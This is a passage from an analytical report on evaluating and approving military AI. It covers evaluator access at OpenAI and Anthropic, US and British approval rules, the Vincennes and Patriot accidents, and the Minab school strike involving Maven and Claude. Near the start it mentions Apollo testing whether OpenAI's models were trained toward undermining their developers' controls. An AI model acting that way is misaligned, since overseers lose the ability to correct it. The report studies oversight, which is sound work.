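Transluce says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors' scopes are very narrow and that none of them can read the company's internal messages. Apollo's staff can freely discuss substantive matters only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others and that no standards yet exist for this kind of work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) also says that standards are lacking, and announces that Anthropic and Accenture each expect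 to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Accenture's business includes helping companies and governments adopt AI, so it is less detached than a non-profit would be.

Anthropic gave METR broader access, but outsiders cannot check the resulting report. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's judgement, much as a minister trusts a department's. That is better than having only Anthropic's word, and because METR was free to disclose the redactions, readers know how far they are relying on its judgement. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank examiners who work inside banks. But examiners get their powers from the law, while METR gets its powers from an agreement with Anthropic,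 which also decides whether a passage falls into a category it may redact.

Neither company's arrangement appears to cover military deployments. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI wrote that its first assessments focus on models "during training and internal use", and METR's November report on Anthropic was about the company's research. The findings could still matter to a defence buyer. Apollo, for example, will examine whether training gave OpenAI's models an incentive to undermine their developers' controls, and whether anyone would detect this in a model's reasoning. No army should want a model in its headquarters if the findings are bad, but good findings would be much weaker evidence about a military version, which may have different safeguards and will work with classified data and tools that Apollo never saw.

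A defence ministry could put its own cleared evaluators inside both the model developer and the company that builds the model into military software. Under one of Transluce's terms, which would be worth copying, a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the complete report even if OpenAI redacts the public version. A military evaluator could similarly publish a short report and give the full one to the minister and a cleared committee of legislators.

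### Aircraft and the use of force

Passengers who can't explain how an airliner works still trust it because engineers test aircraft, airlines keep maintenance records and investigators publish the causes of crashes. By the same reasoning, a commander might need a low error rate and good records but not explanations. The experiments give this view some support, since explanations have rarely helped people catch mistakes.

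Aviation also shows what happens when a manufacturer discloses too little. The Boeing 737 MAX had a system that could automatically push the plane's nose down, and Boeing left it out of the pilots' manuals. Faulty sensor data triggered the system on two flights, in 2018 and 2019, and 346 people died. Regulators had certified the aircraft, and passengers had no reason to doubt it. Pilots needed to know that the system was there and what it would do if a sensor failed, but not how its software worked.

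Killing someone also requires a justification that flying a passenger does not. Under the law of war, attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. Saying that the software is usually right does little to justify targeting a particular house, and even less if real targets are so rare that most alerts are false.

A commander has to give a reason for a strike, and can sometimes do so without explaining the software. If the software finds a video of men loading rockets into a launcher, the commander can point to the video. Nobody needs to know how the software picked it out of a thousand hours of footage, and a good test record is enough for that job, as it is for an aircraft. But if the only evidence that a man is a fighter is a score that software calculated from his phone records, the commander has nothing to check. The commander can say what share of people with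 such scores are not fighters, but not whether this man is one of them. Even an excellent test record is not a reason to kill him, so a force should not strike on a score alone.

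## Rules on who may approve military AI, and on what evidence

Test results are of little use unless someone with the power to reject a system must review them before it is used in war. In the United States, how senior that person is depends mainly on whether the AI is part of a weapon and whether it chooses its own targets.

An army could use the invented launcher detector in a headquarters, where it would put alerts on a map and a commander would decide whether to strike. It could also build the software into a missile that homes in on a launcher an operator has selected, or into an armed drone that searches an area and attacks any launcher it finds. The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. The 2023 version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, treats these three uses very differently.

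| Use of the detector | Legal review as a weapon | Testing under the directive | Senior review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts on a headquarters map | Not normally | No | No |
| Missile aimed at a launcher the operator selected | Yes | Yes | No |
| Drone that selects its own launchers | Yes | Yes | Yes, twice |

A false alert could kill the same tractor driver in all three cases, but the directive excludes systems that are not weapons, so Maven and Agent Network appear to fall outside it. Although they still need a cybersecurity approval called an authorization to operate, a system can be secure against hackers and still mistake tractors for launchers. The Pentagon's ethical principles also call for testing.

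The difference exists because a commander stands between the headquarters software and the strike, but a commander who lacks the time or information to notice a mistake offers little protection. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software-run process from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system, which would bring much more of this software under the directive.

It can also be unclear whether a weapon needs senior review. An operator may select a group of targets, such as a particular tank formation, but not a whole class, such as every tank of one model. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a hypothetical drone swarm sent after a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. If the drones hunt them one by one, it is unclear whether they are still attacking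 targets that a person chose.

### How the armed drone gets approved

The drone needs approval before formal development and again before fielding. The first approval must come from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest-ranking military officer. There may be little to test yet, so they mostly examine the design and the plans. For example, they have to verify that the drone will finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended and, if it can't, will stop or ask an operator. They also need a test plan and a preliminary legal review.

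In the legal review, lawyers decide whether anyone could use the weapon lawfully. Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*, note that American policy has required these reviews since 1974. The lawyers consider whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes needless suffering, and whether soldiers can direct it at military targets. The last question depends on test results, because a drone that can't tell launchers from lorries may be unlawful to use where there are lorries. A favourable review doesn't make every later strike lawful, so the commander still has to judge each use.

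The directive also requires "rigorous" and realistic testing, including against an enemy who adapts. Testers have to look for unexpected behaviour and test later changes to the software. But the directive sets no maximum error rate, and requires only that the risk of unintended attacks fall to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". A single maximum would be hard to justify, since the same drone is much safer over an empty desert than near a town. Someone still has to choose a maximum for each weapon, and the public doesn't learn what it is.

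Before the military fields the drone, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research official as one of the three reviewers. The reviewers verify that the tests covered realistic conditions, operators have suitable training, and the legal review is complete. Developers must also have shown that they can reprogram the drone quickly if it behaves in unintended ways, and someone must be monitoring its data and surroundings for changes.

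All three officials have to approve the drone, so any one of them can stop it. This is the clearest power of refusal in the American rules, and the directive ties it to specific evidence. But all three answer to a defense secretary who wants AI in use quickly, and outsiders cannot tell whether they ever refuse anything. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that the Pentagon would not discuss the review of any particular weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) called for more transparent reviews and pointed out that the directive does not bind the CIA, which has also used armed drones.

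The drone needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures become "substantially" different from those the officials approved. Moving it from farmland to a city would surely count, but retraining it monthly on new pictures might not. A working group can advise on whether a weapon needs review, but only when the organisation that owns it asks, and an owner in a hurry could decide that a change is too minor to ask about. The officials could prevent this by writing limits into the original approval, such as allowing retraining only if each new version passes the same test on 3,200 vehicles.

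### Exemptions and waivers

Some autonomous weapons don't need senior review. The most important are operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles with people aboard against sudden or massed attacks, and that fire only at objects such as missiles and drones. Supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles are also exempt. All exempt weapons still need testing and a legal review.

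For other weapons, the reviewing officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". An army could then field the drone without the three approvals, but the waiver does not remove the directive's separate requirements for testing and legal review.

The directive sets no time limit on a waiver, but the defence authorization act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to give Congress an estimate of how long each one will last. According to AGORA's archived copy of the provision, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, the Pentagon must send the defence committees this estimate within 30 days of issuing a waiver, along with the reason for it and a description of the weapon. It must also include legal reviews in its reports to Congress on lethal autonomous weapons. The provision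 gives Congress no veto, and the weapon could have been in combat for weeks before the notice arrives. But if a waiver expected to last three months is still in force a year later, legislators can ask why.

### The January strategy

The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, made speed the priority in its AI strategy of 9 January 2026. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". The strategy lists test and evaluation among the possible "blockers" to rapid fielding, along with contracting, hiring and authorizations to operate.

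The strategy created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. It therefore can't waive tests required by law, such as the first operational tests that a major weapons programme must complete before full production. But much AI software is not bought as a major weapons programme, and the ethical principles, the testing guidance and Directive 3000.09 are policy rather than statute. The strategy does not mention the directive, so it is unclear whether the board could waive a senior review or only the deputy secretary could. It is also unclear whether Congress would have to be told if the board did so, because the notification law covers waivers "under" the directive.

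The strategy also requires the Pentagon's AI office to arrange with vendors for the latest models to be ready for deployment within 30 days of public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying models. The office must make rapid deployment possible but doesn't have to deploy every model, so an official could still reject a bad one. However, the strategy doesn't specify who is responsible for rejecting models or what evidence would justify a rejection.

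The department's measures of success add to the pressure. The AI office has to rank projects by speed and impact, and funding will depend mainly on how much people use each system and on its effect on missions. Impact could be measured in a way that includes accuracy, but the strategy doesn't require error rates. A project manager who skips testing for errors might look successful until something goes wrong, because spending two months finding out how often a system is wrong will look slow in the monthly report.

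### NSPM-11 and the directive's missing update

President Trump's instructions of 5 June, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), call for the most advanced models to reach national security staff "without delay" and for agencies to remove unnecessary barriers. They also call for all the AI that agencies adopt to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, with rigorous testing. The memorandum doesn't state that testing must come before deployment.

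The memorandum defines a robust system as one that maintains a level of performance even "outside intended operating conditions", which few test programmes could show. A reliable system must "perform as required", but the memorandum does not specify what is required or who decides.

Kane and Chaudhry complain that the memorandum names no office responsible for assurance, directs no funding to it, and mandates new models within a month. The 30-day goal comes from the January strategy, not the memorandum, and the first complaint is only partly right. The memorandum gives the defense secretary, the director of national intelligence and the director of the National Security Agency 120 days to write a joint assurance strategy and submit standard testing methods, which may stay unpublished. These officials therefore write the rules, but the memorandum doesn't specify who decides whether a particular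 model has passed.

The memorandum also ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and then review it every year. The 2012 version had lasted until 2023. Wood and Hamilton still described the 2023 review process as in force on 23 September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December. It may have missed the deadline, or may have finished a revision without publishing it.

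Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) worried that the 90-day deadline for the new directive was too short to analyse the risks to American troops. He asked how the directive would prevent friendly fire, including from AI targeting recommendations. An accident could also lead an ally to withdraw permission for American forces to use its bases or airspace, and he warned that an enemy might deliberately cause one by manipulating a hastily fielded system. That risk is a good reason to test systems against enemy manipulation, but a longer deadline would help only if the Pentagon used the time to work out what evidence to require.

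### What Congress has added

The 2026 act takes a first step towards covering headquarters software, because its rules on assessing AI apply whether or not the AI is part of a weapon. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), the act sets up a team to assess AI models across the department, and the team must assess the major systems by 2028 and close by 2030. Lawfare adds that the assessment framework must include testing procedures, security requirements and compliance with ethical principles.

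However, the head of the Pentagon's AI office leads the team. That office also runs Agent Network and has to meet the strategy's speed targets, so it will be assessing its own projects. The deadline is also a poor fit for models that the department wants to replace within weeks, since an assessment in 2028 could come several replacements later.

Congress has barred the Pentagon from using some AI because of the supplier's nationality, regardless of how well the product performs. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes a ban on AI from DeepSeek and from companies in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, with waivers for purposes such as research and counterterrorism.

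The Senate's draft of the 2027 act would go further by writing the directive's senior review into law, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). A board that can waive only non-statutory requirements could then no longer waive the review, and the Pentagon could no longer abolish it by rewriting the directive. The draft also spells out what the directive's undefined standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" would require. Operators would need to be able to supervise and stop a system, and the system would have to keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets.

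The draft would also create a repository for failures and near misses. The House Armed Services Committee's draft includes a programme for reporting AI incidents and a framework for deploying models rapidly. Neither draft had become law by early December.

### The independent test office

The armed services test their own weapons, and a service that has spent years on a drone will want it to pass. Congress therefore created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, in 1983, which reports to both the defense secretary and Congress. Under Directive 3000.09, the office sets standards for testing autonomous weapons in realistic conditions, approves or rejects the test plans for programmes it oversees, and evaluates the results. It can tell Congress that a weapon performed badly, but its director isn't one of the three officials whose approval the drone needs.

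In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff by about half, from 94 people to 46 (30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader), and ended its contractor support. He said a review had found redundant and non-essential functions, and he expected to save more than $300 million a year. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. But the Senate draft would make the same office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work against adaptive enemies.

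The office's 46 remaining staff oversee testing of everything from ships to satellites, and the Pentagon doesn't appear to publish how many of them specialise in AI. Showing that an agent's serious-error rate is below 1 in 1,000 requires experts to judge 3,000 of its plans. If each plan takes an expert two hours, that is 6,000 hours of work. Finishing within 30 days of a model's release, or about 21 eight-hour working days, would take roughly 36 experts.

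The services and the AI office could supply most of those experts, and the independent office would only need to check their work. But the AI office's responsible-AI staff was badly short of people in February. Testers could also settle for showing that the error rate is below 1 in 100. That would take only about 300 plans, which four experts could judge in the same time. A commander would then need to know that as many as 1 plan in 100 might contain a serious error.

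### Whether slow approval costs more lives

Hegseth argues that delay is itself dangerous. In Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he calls barriers such as testing and contracting "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". The argument is easiest to accept for defence against drones, because a base that waits a year for a better interceptor may lose people whom the interceptor would have saved. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, quotes a spokesperson for the American counter-drone task force as saying that the task force would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat".

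Review can also leave soldiers with worse software. Wood and Hamilton point out that models benefit from retraining on current battlefield data, and that testing a new version can take longer than making the next one. Suppose a company retrains the launcher detector every 30 days and each review takes 90. The army can use either a version that is at least three months old or one that nobody has reviewed. The old version may not recognise the enemy's latest decoys, so it could well be the more dangerous of the two.

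The senior review doesn't cause every delay, however. Supervised defences that protect bases from drones are exempt from it, so abolishing it would do little for a base waiting for an interceptor. Wood and Hamilton also argue that cutting bureaucracy can't remove the main difficulty, which is that testing machine learning takes time. The Pentagon could help settle whether testing or approval causes more of the delay by publishing how long each step takes. If a drone spends two weeks in testing and eight months waiting for signatures, it would make sense to speed up the approvals rather than the testing.

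Kane and Chaudhry criticise the new approach, though they think the Pentagon was right to remove many of the barriers. They warn that operators will bypass unevaluated models, but give no example of a unit doing this. The West Point cadets were wary of a less-tested adviser and the war college officers preferred regulation, which gives the warning some support, although both groups were responding to written descriptions. If a vendor or a general falsely assures soldiers that a model has passed its tests, they will probably rely on it until it fails. The greater danger may therefore be that people trust an unevaluated system. Kane and Chaudhry also warn that fluent recommendations with exact coordinates may encourage operators to defer to a model.

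Wood and Hamilton suggest placing legal and operational advisers inside defence companies, which could consult them at any time. An adviser could tell the drone's developers in the first month, rather than the last, that the lawyers will want separate error rates for civilian lorries. This should save time without weakening the evidence. But an adviser who has spent two years helping a company may find it hard to reject its product, so someone else should make the final decision.

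The Pentagon also plans to bring its scattered drone programmes under a new Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that planners want the command to start operating by October 2027 and will ask Congress for powers to buy equipment. A single command would turn soldiers' complaints into orders for new drones more quickly. It would also have a strong interest in its own purchases passing their tests, which makes an outside tester more important.

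### Britain's approval levels

Britain's main rule, the defence ministry's JSP 936, covers AI in general, so it would apply to both the drone and the headquarters version of the launcher detector. Each major defence organisation appoints a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who answers for how its projects apply the ministry's ethical principles. Project teams assess the ethical risks, and riskier projects need more senior approval, with the most serious cases going to ministers.

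Risk is a better basis for deciding who must approve a system than whether the software is part of a weapon. A system that recommends people to kill should need more senior approval than one that defends a ship against missiles, even though only the second is a weapon. But someone has to rate the risk first, and a team that wants quick approval has a reason to rate it low. The senior officer who might object belongs to the same organisation. JSP 936 calls for evidence from testing throughout a system's life but, like the American directive, sets no general error rate. It is ministry policy, not law, so the ministry can change it.

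Legal reviews of weapons have a firmer basis in Britain than in the United States. Britain has joined the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, and Article 36 obliges its members to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined, although its policy requires similar reviews. Britain does not appear to publish how often it refuses AI projects under JSP 936, so there is no way to tell whether its broader rule stops more bad systems.

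### NATO and international declarations

Most of the international rules on military AI are political promises.

| Agreement | Who has joined | Legally binding? | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Most states, including Britain but not the United States | Yes | Each state reviews its own weapons |
| NATO's principles of responsible use (2021) | NATO members | No | Mainly each member |
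| Political Declaration on military AI (2023) | 58 states by late 2024, including the United States and Britain but not China or Russia | No | Each state |
| Declaration at the REAIM summit in A Coruña (2026) | 35 of the 85 countries present, including Britain but not the United States or China | No | Each state |

NATO's six principles for military AI are lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. The alliance has a Data and AI Review Board to help put them into practice. NATO can refuse to buy a system for its own headquarters, but it can't stop a member from using it. So in a joint operation, a Polish or British commander might receive a target from American software that their own government has never reviewed.

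The United States launched the Political Declaration at the first REAIM summit, one of a series of conferences on responsible military AI. States that endorse it promise to conduct legal reviews, test their systems, and have senior officials oversee uses with serious consequences. It covers decision-support systems as well as weapons, so on this point the United States has promised more internationally than its own Directive 3000.09 requires. The declaration doesn't specify how much testing is enough, and no outside body can demand to see the results.

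A treaty on autonomous weapons could be stricter. The United Nations had hoped to conclude one by 2026 but failed, which Just Security attributes partly to disagreement over how to define such weapons. Even an agreed definition would probably exclude software that finds targets for a person to approve.

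## Accidents and wartime use as evidence

Accidents can reveal faults that testers missed, but only if someone investigates them. To learn from an accident, a force has to record what happened, find the cause, correct it, and test the correction in the conditions that led to the accident. Until the correction passes those tests, the force may need to restrict or withdraw the system, and commanders should place less trust in the function that failed, though not necessarily in the rest of the system.

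Finding the cause matters because similar accidents can call for opposite remedies. American forces shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after a crew misinterpreted data that its system had recorded correctly. In 2003, they shot down a British and an American aircraft after crews trusted incorrect information from their system.

### The USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The ship had Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft by radar and displays the tracks to the crew. About seven minutes after take-off, the Vincennes fired two missiles at the airliner and killed all 290 people aboard.

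The US military's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared what crew members remembered with the ship's data tapes.

| | What crew members reported | What the tapes recorded |
|---|---|---|
| **Transponder** | A military code associated with F-14 fighters | A civilian code only |
| **Altitude** | Descending towards the ship | Climbing steadily, past 12,000 feet |
| **Speed** | Increasing, as in an attack | About 380 knots, normal for a climbing airliner |

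The military code probably came from a different aircraft. An operator had left a transponder reader set to the airport's position after the airliner had flown on, and it may have picked up a military aircraft on the ground. Once someone had announced an F-14, others interpreted what they saw to fit that idea, which Fogarty called "scenario fulfillment". The captain had less than four minutes between hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire. A year earlier, Iraqi missiles had killed 37 sailors on the USS Stark, and the Navy had since stressed that captains need not wait for an attacker to shoot first. That message may have contributed to the captain's decision to fire on the airliner.

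Aegis displayed the aircraft's code, height and speed, but people had to work out what the aircraft was, and a fighter can transmit a civilian code. The large screens in front of the captain didn't show altitude, so someone had to read it off a small display and call it out. Kahn and colleagues treat the case as algorithm aversion, saying the crew rejected Aegis's correct identification of the aircraft as an airliner, but this overstates what Aegis did.

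Later analysts have suggested another reason for the reports of a descent. Aegis had changed the airliner's track number and given the old number to an American aircraft far away, which was descending. Anyone who typed in the old number would have read correct data about the American aircraft. If that is what happened, the design was partly to blame, and trusting Aegis more would not have helped.

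Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, but recommended improving its displays and studying how stress affects crews. In 1990 the Navy began a research programme on decisions under stress, which developed new displays and team training. The Navy reasonably kept Aegis in service, because withdrawing it would have deprived crews of its accurate data without reducing their stress.

### Patriot batteries, 2003

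Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to base, killing both crew members. The software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and showed it heading for the battery. The soldiers, who had about a minute to decide, checked for a friendly transponder signal, found none and fired.

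A British board of inquiry found several causes. The software's criteria for recognising these missiles covered types from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have, and were so broad that a Tornado coming in to land could meet them. The Tornado's transponder had probably lost power. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the soldiers had a poorer picture of the air traffic around them.

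On 2 April a Patriot system misidentified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and the battery shot it down, killing the pilot. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), commanders had tried to prevent a second accident by keeping launchers on standby after the first. When a false missile track appeared, an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready, and the system fired because it was in automatic mode. The precaution had added a step before firing but had not changed what the software would do once the launchers were ready. A rehearsal with a false track might have exposed the problem.

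The Defense Science Board's 2005 report on Patriot judged the system's missile defence a success because it had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it covered. The system was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This made sense for a heavy missile attack, in which people would be too slow. But Iraq fired few missiles, while the coalition flew 41,000 sorties past about 60 Patriot units. The board pointed out that the units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a tiny error rate could lead to a shootdown.

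The board recommended better identification of friendly aircraft, better links between batteries and the rest of the force, and more control for operators. More control alone would not have saved the Tornado, because the crew that shot it down had decided to fire and nothing on their screen showed that the decision was wrong. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot after the shootdowns, also argued for much deeper training, because people who mostly watch an automatic system are poorly prepared to overrule it.

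### What is established about Minab

The United States and Israel began their war on Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026). Kane and Chaudhry put the pace at more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials told reporters Maven had helped identify the most important targets and choose weapons.

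On the first morning, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. In April an Iranian prosecutor put the final toll at 156, including 120 pupils. Airwars (2026), a non-profit that tracks civilian harm, has since identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or under. A UN fact-finding mission gave the same two figures, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The mission attributed the attack to the United States and found reasonable grounds to believe it was a war crime.

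President Trump at first blamed Iran, as AFP's *What we know about alleged strike on Iran school* (2026) reported on 9 March. Within days, Michigan Public (2026) quoted a US official as saying that a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault. By June, the most the US government had said publicly was that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a neighbouring base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's armed forces.

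The Pentagon had still not published its investigation's findings by 26 November (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*), and does not appear to have done so by 5 December. More than 120 House Democrats asked on 12 March whether Maven helped to identify the school as a target (Air Force Times). Legislators demanded the findings again in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the 3 November midterm elections.

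There is good evidence that American missiles hit the school, although the government has not formally accepted responsibility. AI's role is much less certain, because almost everything known about it comes from unnamed people talking to journalists.

### What press accounts say went wrong

The school building had once been inside the IRGC compound. According to Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, it was walled off from the base some time between 2013 and 2016. By 2026 the school had its own website. EconoTimes's summary of Bloomberg's reporting cites sources who say that military records still listed the site as an IRGC facility, that Maven included it among its recommended targets, and that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much.

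Other reports suggest that the US military had the information it needed. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019, but that nobody involved in the strike saw the note because the relevant systems weren't connected. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, CNN's sources instead said that the Pentagon's own target-development platform had repeatedly alerted staff to recheck outdated intelligence, and that staff ignored the alerts for "expediency".

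The two reports could both be true if the analyst's note was about this building and the alerts showed only that the file was old. But the reports suggest different failures, which investigators could tell apart with good logs.

| Possible failure | What the logs would show | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-date record | A military site on the screen, with no sign that its use had changed | Connected databases, and a comparison of old and new satellite photographs |
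| Ignored warning | An alert about the file's age, and someone dismissing it | Software that blocks approval until someone has checked the site |
| Too much trust in Maven | Less checking of Maven's recommendations than of sites chosen by people | Training, and a display of the source and date behind each recommendation |

More than one of these could have happened. If they all did, fixing the database alone would leave staff ready to dismiss the next alert.

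Some officials deny that AI was to blame. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that its sources attributed the strike to human error, and that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared satellite photographs. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. He may well be right, but Maven could still have contributed if that person relied on its recommendation.

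Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). That could be true in a narrow sense even if Maven recommended the school, because software that passes on a wrong record has arguably worked as designed, as Aegis did. A better design might still have stopped the strike. Outsiders also can't easily judge what evidence exists while the Pentagon's investigation is unpublished.

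Accounts of Claude's part in the campaign differ. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command used Claude, through Maven, to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Both may describe the same function, since a ranked list of points of interest could be called a list of targets. Neither account establishes that Claude processed the school's record.

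Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026). A developer can't correct its model's part in an accident without knowing whether the model was involved. For instance, if Claude had summarised the file and left out the file's date, Anthropic's engineers would need to see that summary.

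### Human approval at a thousand targets a day

On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI and human rights. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to guarantee control of AI-enabled decisions. The commission's notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two other research and policy organisations, and a university. None represented the Pentagon, Palantir or Anthropic, the organisations most likely to know how long reviewers spent on each target.

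One of the witnesses, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, later told O'Connor that operators have very little time to check that they are aiming at legitimate military targets, and that this will lead to mistakes. Human Rights Watch (2026) wants the speed and scale of military AI to stay "within the cognitive capacities of users".

A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, but each review could have taken longer because many people work at once and planners had probably prepared much of the first day's list before the war. Suppose it takes half an hour to compare old and new photographs of a site and look up who uses it now. A thousand sites would then take 500 hours of work, which 42 people could do in one twelve-hour shift. In a cell of 20 people, the size that the 18th Airborne Corps used in its exercises, each person would need 25 hours.

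Real control at this speed is therefore possible, but it takes many people, and Maven's supporters advertise how few the system needs. If software lets a force propose targets ten times faster but doesn't speed up checking whether a building is now a school, the force needs ten times as many checkers to keep up. Central Command seems to have reduced its capacity to check instead. Bloomberg reported that specialists in civilian harm did not assess the Minab site, and linked their absence to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role.

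Legislators could also ask whether a target that nobody has had time to review stays on the list until the next day or is struck unless someone objects. Reviewers control the pace in the first case but not in the second, even if an officer's name is on every approval.

The software could do some of the checking by comparing satellite photographs, searching for schools that have websites, and sending the oldest files to people first. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features and so don't get them. Testers would still need to measure how often the checking software missed a school, because reviewers would start to rely on it too.

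### Why a combat record is hard to read

The published record of Maven's use in a large war doesn't show that the system has proved itself, though a commander could easily conclude that it has. Officials have mostly published how many targets they struck and how much time they saved. Even if every target was correct, the total wouldn't show that Maven had helped to choose the targets that mattered. According to an Axios report cited by O'Connor, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told the Pentagon in July that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers in November. Feldstein argues that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory.

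Strikes on the wrong target can also easily go unnoticed. The world learned about Minab because the missiles killed more than a hundred children and parents, teachers and journalists could speak about it. Even then, Airwars had to go through dozens of sources to establish who had died. If a missile destroys an empty warehouse that the target file wrongly describes as an arms store, perhaps only the owner knows about the mistake. Suppose 2% of 13,000 strikes, or 260, hit the wrong place, and outsiders discover one in ten of them. The public would know of 26 mistakes, and the error rate would appear to be 0.2%.

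A force can get a better estimate by investigating a random sample of strikes instead of waiting for complaints. If it examined 300 strikes and found that six had hit the wrong kind of site, it could be 95% confident that the true rate was between about 0.7% and 4.3%. Investigators can't visit most sites in enemy territory, but they can compare each target's file with satellite photographs taken just before the strike. This would reveal a base that had become a school, but not a house whose occupants had moved out. Lewis considers checking the results more important than whether a human or a machine makes the decision, because a force that doesn't check can't tell whether its tools are making things better or worse.

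Even if we knew the error rate, we could not tell whether Maven had raised or lowered it, because nobody fought the same campaign without it. Outdated records caused disasters long before AI. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after the CIA mistook it for a Yugoslav arms agency. George Tenet, the CIA's director, told Congress that the databases meant to catch such mistakes had the wrong location for the embassy, and that an intelligence officer had raised doubts but the strike went ahead. Press accounts of Minab describe a very similar failure. Lewis says that civilian casualties often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI which merely copies existing military tasks can speed up such errors.

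The number of strikes complicates the comparison further. If Maven halved the error rate but allowed three times as many strikes, the number of wrong strikes would rise by half. An officer who says that Maven makes targeting more accurate and a critic who says that it kills more civilians could then both be right. To measure the error rate separately, a force could have some analysts use Maven and others use the older tools to assess the same old files, including some for sites whose use has changed. This test would not reproduce the pressure of a war.

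### What an incident-reporting scheme would need

Both of Congress's draft defence bills for 2027 include schemes for reporting failures of military AI. The usefulness of either scheme would depend on what people report and what happens after they report it.

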